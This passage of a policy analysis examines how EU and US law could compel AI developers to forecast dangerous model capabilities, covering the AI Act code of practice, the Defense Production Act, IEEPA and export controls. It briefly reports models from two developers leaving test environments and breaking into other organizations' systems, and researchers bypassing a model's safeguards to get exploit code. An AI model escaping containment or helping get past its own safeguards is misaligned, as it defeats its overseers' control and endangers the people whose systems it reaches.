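If a company such as Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same Article 55 duties as a signatory, but it has to show compliance in another way.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Articles 52 and 55 | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| Estimate of when a model will exceed its current tier | Committed to it in the code | No express duty |
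| How the company shows compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are adequate |
| What the AI Office sees | Unredacted framework within five business days | The reported measures, plus answers to what may be more frequent requests |

The European Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the code carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the code. A company that makes no forecasts would then have to explain how it prepares for more capable models without them. It could argue that it tests models often enough during training to catch a dangerous ability in time. That might be a good answer if the tests had a well-chosen safety margin.

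Article 91 of the act also lets the Commission demand the documents a company has drawn up under Article 55, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission has a strong case for seeing a company's internal forecast if the company's safety decisions depend on it. It is less clear that the Commission could make a company produce a new forecast. The company could argue that a request for information covers only what it already knows, and that a new forecast would be new analysis. The Commission could reply that nobody can judge whether safeguards will be ready in time without an estimate of when they will be needed.

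A company that doesn't sign therefore avoids the explicit commitment to forecast, but it may face more questions about forecasting. This gives companies some reason to sign and to remain signatories, though it would be a weak reason for a company that had already decided to minimize its dealings with the AI Office.

### Pooling estimates across companies

Signatories meet with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the office chairs. At the third meeting, on March 27, 2026, participants discussed how to forecast when models might reach higher levels of capability. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, which they could update regularly and use in their risk assessments. Research organizations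 presented methods, and CADE expected further work to refine them.

An industry forecast would help a small company that can't afford a forecasting team, and it would let the AI Office notice when one company's dates were far from everyone else's. But an average would hide the chance that at least one company has a model above the novice threshold, which is what a government most needs to know. Suppose three companies give a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of having such a model by the end of the year. The average is 33%. The chance that at least one of them has it is 50% if the outcomes depend entirely on the same causes, so that the other two succeed only when the most likely company does. If the outcomes are independent, the chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), or 72%. The real figure is probably between the two, since the companies use similar methods but train different models. The AI Office would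 do better to collect the separate estimates and calculate this figure itself.

The companies would also have to forecast the same event. They don't under Measure 1.1, because each company uses its own tiers and starts from the highest tier its own models have reached. The taskforce could solve this by agreeing on a few common thresholds for the shared forecast and leaving companies free to use other tiers in their frameworks.

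Confidentiality is another obstacle. A forecast for an unreleased model can reveal when a company expects to finish it and how capable it will be, and competition law generally discourages rivals from sharing such information. If companies sent their estimates to the AI Office and got back only the combined result, they would reveal less to one another, though with only a handful of companies, a competitor might still guess which estimate came from whom.

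At the fourth meeting, on July 17, the taskforce discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach when competitors deploy increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If companies' forecasts were shared, a company that learned its rivals expected to pass a tier within months might prepare better safeguards or start preparing a case for using such a clause.

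### A model answer and the public record

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a fairly complete estimate could look like. It gives the purpose as "To help deploy appropriate mitigations in time". For each risk, the company fills in the probability of exceeding its current tier within a stated number of months, three percentiles, and the reasoning. METR does not present the document as an ideal policy, and the numbers are blank. The pathogen developer could fill most of them in from its January form:

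| Part of METR's template | The pathogen developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Probability within a stated number of months | 50% within 8 months |
| 10th percentile | Early July |
| 50th percentile | August 31 |
| 90th percentile | After December 31 of next year |
| Justification | The small trial version answers 71% of the laboratory questions correctly, against 58% for the current model |
| Underlying assumptions | Training starts in March with the planned computing power, and biology papers stay in the data |
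| Uncertainty factors | Scores of the half-trained model in May; a possible decision to remove virology papers; progress by rivals |

The early July figure assumes that the probability rises evenly between the form's dates of June 30 and August 31. The form stops at 80%, so it gives only a lower limit for the 90th percentile. The template would make the company consider the remaining 20%, which officials need to know how late a model might reach the higher risk tier.

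The template's example tiers have quickly become outdated. For cyberattacks, METR suggests a model that can solve, half the time, challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Models from leading developers would probably have reached this tier by now, judging by the 14-hour horizon that AISI measured on different cyber tasks. A model reaches the similar example tier for AI research by completing, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or by more than doubling the speed of researchers' work. METR leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank.

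Signatories' public statements have been much less specific than the template. OpenAI's 2025 statements about reaching "High" in biology and cybersecurity name a level, as the measure requires, but give no probability or range of dates.

OpenAI did not write these statements to satisfy Measure 1.1, and the estimates it gives the AI Office may be better. The code lets a company keep its full framework confidential, and under METR's template, the company publishes summaries only "as necessary". A company whose public framework contains no dates may still have made an estimate, but outside forecasters can't check its record, and other governments can't use the estimate unless the company shares it with them.

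Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently predict how much more scaling it would take for a model to cross a threshold. A company in that position could say so in its answer, since the measure calls for uncertainties, but it would still have to give an estimate. The 10th percentile might be a few months away and the 90th several years away.

### How the Commission has used its powers

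The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later listed the subjects as security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Her list did not include forecasts.

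Incidents have taken up much of the AI Office's attention since then. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has so far moved from accepting voluntary documents to requiring answers, and it would probably treat a poor forecast the same way.

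The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the summer's incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might receive a forecast about an unreleased model but be unable to demand tests of that model to check the forecast.

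There are good arguments for the Commission's side. Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's life cycle starts with the main training run. Signatories of the code also agree to assess risks before a model goes on sale. A court might take a middle position, exempting a purely experimental model but not one that a company is preparing to sell. The duty would then cover most of the models that matter for forecasts.

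Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request the weights and source code of models it has authority over, and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can use this access to test whether a company's current model has stayed below a tier, which is the starting point of any forecast. These tests require skilled staff. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

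In urgent situations, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case, but only if it finds, at first sight, that the company has infringed the act. Forecasting a dangerous capability does not infringe the act, so an alarming estimate alone would not be enough. The Commission would have a better case if the company had predicted that its August model would reach a higher tier, had listed the safeguards that tier required, and was about to release the model without them.

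## The Defense Production Act as a basis for compelled reports

No American law requires capability forecasts, so a president who wanted them before Congress acted would have to use an existing statute. The most likely choice is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to let the government direct industry during the Korean War. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs and test results.

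Three of the act's seven original titles remain. Title I lets the president order companies to supply goods and services, Title III lets the president pay them to expand production, and Title VII contains various other powers, including the power to collect information under section 705. A demand for forecasts would fall under section 705, but in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against an AI developer, probably under Title I, which is far more coercive.

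### Title I and the threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the act. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I.

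Title I lets the president move a defense order to the front of a company's queue, which the government does regularly. It also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government rationed metals this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but the legal limits of the last two powers are still unclear.

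Anthropic's position depended largely on whether the government was demanding an existing product on new terms or a new product. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions was the same model, while Anthropic could reply that it did not offer Claude on those terms to anyone. A version of Claude retrained to remove its built-in safeguards would look much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the president demand one.

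This distinction also makes Title I a poor basis for requiring forecasts. Under the act's regulations, a company can normally reject a defense order for a service it does not perform, and AI developers do not sell capability forecasts about their own models.

Biden had relied on Title VII, and Rozenshtein points out that Republicans criticized even those reporting requirements as overreach. Biden's precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but it does not settle what the government may ask for.

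### What section 705 allows

Section 705, as quoted in the Federal Register (2024), lets the president obtain information from "any person" and do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the act. The president may also collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

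The act's definition of national defense includes military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The original definition covered only military and atomic energy operations, and Congress has widened it several times since.

President Obama delegated the information power to the Commerce Department in 2012. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to the military. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the bureau's last assessment of the American AI industry was from 1994.

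The government may not disclose what it learns from these surveys unless the president determines that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national defense. A developer could therefore submit a forecast with less fear that competitors would read it, but officials would find the forecast harder to act on. For example, they might need the president's approval to tell DNA synthesis companies that a particular developer's model might help novices make a pathogen by August. Without that approval, they would have to keep the warning vague enough not to reveal the forecast.

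Willfully refusing to answer is a crime under the statute, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is $10,000, the same as for breaking the confidentiality rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That amount is trivial for a frontier developer and far below the EU's maximum fines. Executives would probably worry more about prison. An honest forecast that turned out wrong would not be a willful refusal, so the penalty would mainly deter companies from ignoring the request.

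### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110, dated October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term means a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

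These examples closely match three of the four areas that developers might have to forecast, leaving out only persuasion. The definition also disregards any safeguards on the model, as the January form in the pathogen example does.

The order cited the act without naming a section. Bullock and colleagues inferred from the order's wording that it relied mainly on section 705, and the bureau later confirmed this.

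On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would have to share their safety data "every time they train a new large language model". By July, the department had published almost nothing else about the requirements, according to Bullock and colleagues.

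On September 11, 2024, the bureau proposed a rule that would have made the reporting regular:

| Part of the proposed rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Training runs covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Computing clusters covered | More than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at full speed, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second |
| Notices to the bureau | Every January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 |
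| Look-ahead | Anything above the thresholds that the company plans to do in the next six months |
| Answers to the bureau's questions | Within 30 days |
| Corrections to incomplete answers | Within 14 days |
| Answers to clarifying questions | Within 7 days, unless the bureau grants an extension |
| After a quarter with nothing to report | The company confirms this every quarter, and can stop after seven in a row |

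The bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A cluster just large enough to be covered could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. Real training is slower, but officials who knew where such clusters were would know which companies could start a covered run at short notice. The rule's definition of training also included reinforcement learning and other later stages, which the standard compute estimate leaves out.

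The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time. A forecast based on a new laboratory trial would take far longer, but one based on existing test results might not add much time.

After each notice, the bureau would have sent the company questions on four topics:

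- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from interference
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company secures them
- the results of red-teaming, and any safety measures taken
- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that concern national security

Bullock and colleagues' summary of the order includes only the first three topics, so the bureau may have added the fourth. The fourth is the most relevant to forecasts because it covers national security risks. The proposed rule also allowed the bureau to ask about other topics, so it could have asked for a forecast without changing the text. A company could still have disputed whether the act allowed the question.

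If the rule had been in force and the pathogen developer's training run had exceeded the threshold, the company's January 15 notice would have included the run planned for March. If the bureau had sent its questions a week later, the answers would have been due on February 21, before training began. Officials would have learned about the planned run, the company's security measures and the red-teaming of its current models, but they would have learned of the 50% estimate only if they asked.

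The trial of the finished model takes place in September, so officials might first have read about it in answers to the October 15 notice. On the same schedule, those answers would have been due on November 21, around the time the model went on sale. One more question in January could have alerted officials roughly six months before the model existed.

Public comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the quarterly duty never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705 or the 2012 order that delegates the power to the Commerce Department. The bureau could therefore survey AI developers again without a new statute, and arguably without a new executive order. If the government needs reports quickly, a survey is also a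 better model than a rule, since the first survey took less than three months.

### Whether a forecast counts as information

Nobody had challenged Biden's reporting requirements in court when Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024, and a demand for forecasts would go further than those requirements. A court would therefore have little precedent to follow.

One objection, which the European Commission could also face, is that a power to "obtain" information does not let officials demand new analysis.

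The American statute gives the government a better answer because it mentions reports separately from records. A company may already have the records officials want to inspect, but it usually has to write a report. The bureau also asks about investment, research and "competitive outlook" in its ordinary surveys, and a company can hardly describe its outlook without making some prediction.

The six-month look-ahead in the proposed rule shows that the bureau believed section 705 could cover future events. But it offers limited support for requiring capability forecasts, because it applied only to a company's own plans and didn't require anyone to predict what a model would be able to do.

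Officials could avoid most of this dispute by asking only for forecasts that a company has already made, along with the test scores and scaling curves behind them, because these are ordinary business records. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have committed to making such forecasts under the European code, so they could not easily claim to have nothing to hand over.

Section 705 also allows officials to question a company's researchers under oath about when they expect a model to cross a threshold, though researchers who don't know could say so. However, companies might write down fewer or vaguer forecasts if they expected the government to demand them.

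### Whether forecasts serve the act's purpose

The more serious objection is that the government would be using a production law to regulate safety. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a policy brief from the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that section 4.2 of Biden's order exceeded the act for this reason.

Section 705 lets the president collect only information needed to administer the act. Mehra reads the act as a way to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for defense. Past presidents used it to expand mining, stockpile medical supplies and speed up vaccine production, all in response to shortages or other tangible needs. AI is not in short supply, and Mehra suspects that the reports would mainly have helped officials design future regulation.

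Mehra also objects to using the act against threats that have not yet emerged, and criticizes Biden for using it to plan for future pandemics. This objection is a bigger problem for forecasts than for test results, because a forecast usually concerns an ability that no model has yet.

In Mehra's view, a lawful order would need to have a concrete link to national defense capabilities, focus on specific and identifiable threats, and use measures tied to tangible defense needs. The link requirement comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a "nexus" between an order by President Clinton and the purposes of the government procurement law he had cited. Like the Defense Production Act, that law gave the president broad discretion.

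Bullock and colleagues were more sympathetic to the government. Two common arguments against Biden's order are that the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency, and they called both "legally dubious". They thought the government was reasonably likely to use Title VII on AI again, though they found it hard to predict how Biden's requirements would fare in court. They also concluded that existing laws could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models.

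Mehra's criticism applies better to the order as a whole than to the bureau's proposed rule. The passages Mehra quotes about fraud, bias and the labeling of AI content describe the order's general aims. In the proposed rule, the bureau gave a defense reason for each group of questions. Makers of military equipment use AI models, so the government needs to know whether the models are reliable and secure. Adversaries may use such models to develop weapons, so it also needs to know whether to invest in countermeasures. This last reason would support a demand for forecasts especially well, because industry needs time to build countermeasures.

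Officials could strengthen the link by tying the forecast to a decision under the act itself. Suppose they are considering using Title III to pay for a protective-mask factory that would take 18 months to build. If work began in January, the factory would open in July of the following year. The pathogen developer gives a 50% chance that one of its models will help novices before the end of this August, so the factory would more likely than not open too late. Officials would need the forecast to decide how much to spend and how soon. Masks are also the kind of tangible product that Mehra says the act is for.

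This reasoning suits some capabilities better than others. A forecast about cyberattacks would help officials protect critical infrastructure, whose protection Congress added to the definition of national defense after the September 11, 2001 attacks. A forecast about automated AI research would directly describe the future capabilities of American industry, since AI developers are part of that industry. The reasoning fits persuasion worst, because it is hard to name anything factories could produce in response.

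Framing the demand as a response to foreign adversaries would also help. Mehra expects courts to defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities for that reason. An order could require companies to forecast when a model will be dangerous enough that a foreign government would gain a serious advantage by stealing it. But Mehra warns that an order needs more than a theoretical benefit against adversaries, and that burdensome disclosure would slow American companies.

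Section 705 lets officials collect a forecast, but not impose restrictions because of it. A requirement that a company delay a model whenever its forecast passed 50% would need a different legal basis. Announcing such a requirement would support Mehra's claim that the real aim was regulation. A court might then be more likely to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A company could also argue that forcing it to state an opinion about the future violates its freedom of speech.

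The government would therefore have a good case for requesting existing forecasts as part of a specific defense study. It would have a weaker but still reasonable case for requiring new forecasts, and its weakest case would be for a permanent reporting duty justified mainly by the general risks of AI.

Most companies would probably comply with a demand for forecasts before contesting it, because refusing is a crime. Rozenshtein reports that a company facing an order under Title I would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it, which can happen within days. The threat of a formal demand might also persuade companies to provide forecasts voluntarily.

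### When the act expires

Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. Recent renewals have been short:

| Most recent renewal | Expiry date |
|---|---|
| Six-year renewal | September 30, 2025 |
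| None (the act lapsed in October and November 2025) | |
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense bill, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest renewal of the Defense Production Act, a short section of a long funding bill, extends the act from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the House cleared the bill on September 1 by 370 votes to 48, and that it became law the next day. The act was therefore still in force in October, when Trump used it to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

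On December 8, three days before the Defense Production Act was due to expire, the House and Senate both released versions of the annual defense bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled all their differences.

Government funding also runs out on December 11. According to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026), Senate leaders wanted one large package to fund the government into early 2027, possibly including the defense bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Congress has used both kinds of bill to renew the act in the past year, so either could renew it again. If neither does in time, section 705 will lapse.

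Another pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring provisions for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it in April by 41 votes to 0, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

The bill would raise the maximum fines for withholding information and for breaching confidentiality from $10,000 to $100,000. It would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no such limit on collecting information. The bill would also create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense, and capability forecasts would be useful to that study.

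Repeated short renewals are a particular problem for a forecast that companies must update every quarter. If the bureau's rule had been in force, a notice would have been due on October 15, 2025, during the lapse, and a company could have argued that it did not have to send it. The same could happen to a notice due on January 15, 2027 if the act expires on December 11. A one-time survey is less vulnerable if the answers are due before the act expires.

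One of the Act's permanent provisions could support a voluntary alternative. It lets companies make government-approved agreements that serve the national defense, with some protection from antitrust law. Developers could use such an agreement to pool their forecasts, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage.

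## Emergency and export control powers

A president could also look for authority in two statutes about foreign dealings. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) covers transactions with a foreign connection during a declared emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreign nationals. Bullock and colleagues list both, after the Defense Production Act, among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier AI. Neither statute expires, and a willful violation of either can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

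### How IEEPA works

According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a president can use IEEPA after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

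The president can easily declare the emergency that IEEPA requires. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress can end one only by passing a joint resolution, which needs a two-thirds majority in both houses if the president vetoes it.

The reporting power is in a separate paragraph, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(2). It lets the president require any person to keep records of a covered transaction and give complete information about it, under oath, "before, during, or after" the transaction. The president can also demand related contracts, letters and other papers. The president can therefore require forward-looking reports, but only if they help in using the powers over foreign-linked transactions.

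This suits reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these companies verify who their foreign customers were. They would also have reported any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large AI model with potential for cyberattacks. The rule relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. A domestic developer's forecast fits the same steps much less well:

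| Step | Foreign customer of an American cloud company | American developer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Cyberattacks from abroad, declared in 2015 | The same emergency for a cyber forecast; probably a new one for pathogens |
| Foreign threat | The customer may build a model for hacking | Foreigners may steal or misuse the model |
| Covered transaction | The customer rents computing power | None, unless a foreign national has an interest in the model |
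| Content of the report | Who the customer is and what training it plans | What the company expects its own model to be able to do |

Suppose the developer in the pathogen example is an American company that trains its models in its own data center. In January, no foreign government or national has an obvious interest in the model due in August. The government could point to a foreign fund that owns shares in the company, or to foreign subscribers who will pay to use the model. But most large American companies have foreign shareholders or customers, so on that reading IEEPA would let the president demand forecasts from almost any of them.

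A reporting duty on American developers might miss a foreign company that trains its models in an American data center, and reports from cloud companies could fill that gap. The cloud company knows how much computing its customer has rented but not what the finished model will be able to do, so the government would have to make it ask the customer for a capability forecast before renting out the computers.

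### The exception for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and news feeds. In 2020, two federal courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, whose users share videos across borders.

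The exception would not excuse a company from submitting a forecast, since sending a document to the Commerce Department is not an export. It matters more for controls on the models themselves. A chatbot's answer to a user abroad looks a lot like informational material. Model weights are a harder case because they are information but work as software.

If the exception protects foreign users' access to a chatbot, a company could argue that the government has no reason to demand reports about that access. But the exception does not cover some material already under export controls for security reasons, so officials who want to restrict a model have a reason to use export law instead.

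### What the tariff ruling means for reports

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. The majority reasoned that Congress listed nine specific actions in that provision without mentioning tariffs or duties, and that taxing is a different kind of power from regulating.

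A demand for reports has a stronger statutory basis than the tariffs did, because Congress expressly gave the president the power to require reports, and "investigate" is the first of the nine actions. The foreign connection would be the weaker part of the government's case. The majority described the nine actions as ways to sanction foreign actors or to control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A company that sells its models abroad is engaged in foreign commerce, but a forecast about a model still in training has little to do with those sales.

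Another reason the Court gave against the tariffs was that no president had used IEEPA to impose any in almost 50 years. A developer could make the same argument, since no president seems to have used the act to make an American company predict what its products will be able to do.

Only three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for very important decisions. They declined to exempt emergency statutes from it. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

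The doctrine would threaten a ban on releasing models more than it would a reporting duty. The government had said that trade deals reached in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion, while the reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have cost companies very little by comparison. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The ruling therefore doesn't forbid the government from using IEEPA to demand forecasts, but it makes a court less likely to accept a loose reading of "any interest".

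### How export control law reaches a model

ECRA applies to items, which can be physical goods, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security can put an item on its public control list, so that exporting it to certain places requires a license. It can also impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without public comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter, which the government doesn't publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

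If a company lets a foreign national in the United States see controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. If the pathogen developer's weights were a controlled item and one of its researchers in California was a French citizen on a work visa, the company might need a license before she could work with the weights.

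There are three things the government might try to control, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers separately:

- Weights are the clearest case, since they are technology in the ordinary sense. The Biden administration put the weights of some models on the control list in its AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.
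- Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks.
- Use of a model over the internet is the weakest case. The weights stay on the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software online. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access.

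The bureau can also demand existing records from anyone subject to ECRA, and exporters generally have to keep theirs for five years. Officials could probably obtain an internal forecast that affected whether a company needed a license. They would have a much weaker case for ordering a company that was not exporting anything to produce a new forecast.

Officials can ask for more when a company applies for an export license. If the pathogen developer wanted to send its current weights to a data center in Germany, officials could ask when it expected its models to give novices real help, and refuse the license if it didn't answer. They could also require quarterly updates to the estimate as a condition of the license. The company could still avoid the question by keeping the weights in the United States, so this pressures it to report but doesn't require it to.

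A company with customers and staff from many countries could find the pressure hard to resist, but it wouldn't affect developers that don't need a license. Export rules generally exclude technology that anyone can freely obtain, so a company that published its weights for download would probably not have to apply. A license requirement may also prompt a forecast too late for it to be useful. If the pathogen developer first applied in October for the model it planned to sell in November, officials would get its answers too late for the warning they needed in January.

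### The June order

In 2026 the Trump administration used a voluntary arrangement and export controls within two weeks of each other. The voluntary arrangement began on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review new models. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew that draft hours before the planned signing in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in competing with China.

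The signed order directed officials to design a framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

The framework covers a model only if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on classified tests, that it meets a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help novices make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The framework therefore leaves out one of the capabilities that governments most want to forecast.

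Developers can also ask officials whether a model "under development" meets the threshold. This is the closest thing to a forecast in the order, because a company that asked early would have to describe what it expected the finished model to do. But the order does not require an estimate, a date or a probability.

Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. That was enough to set up a voluntary program, but Just Security argues that a compulsory one would need a statute, existing or new, and that courts would quickly block any attempt without one.

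### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter ordering it to stop all access by foreign nationals, including those it employed. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

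Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government has not published the letter or its legal basis. Just Security and Rozenshtein both think ECRA is the most likely basis. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

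The dispute began with a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

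Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it shows that the two sides disagreed about whether a finished model gave attackers more help than they could already get elsewhere. A forecast of when Fable 5 would be able to write such code would not have settled that disagreement, though an agreed threshold and baseline, which a useful forecast also needs, might have.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had also agreed to security commitments.

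### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. Instead, on June 26, it gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

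The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A White House official disputed this kind of description, telling CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases by private companies (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Even so, Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered skipping the review risky (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026).

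### Whether companies share forecasts under the framework

There is no public evidence that they do. The White House finished the framework around August 1 but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, listed basic questions that were still unanswered, such as which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments.

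Ramkumar's sources said it asks makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them for testing before release. American models with openly available weights are exempt. The tests described are of existing models, though the full text may include more.

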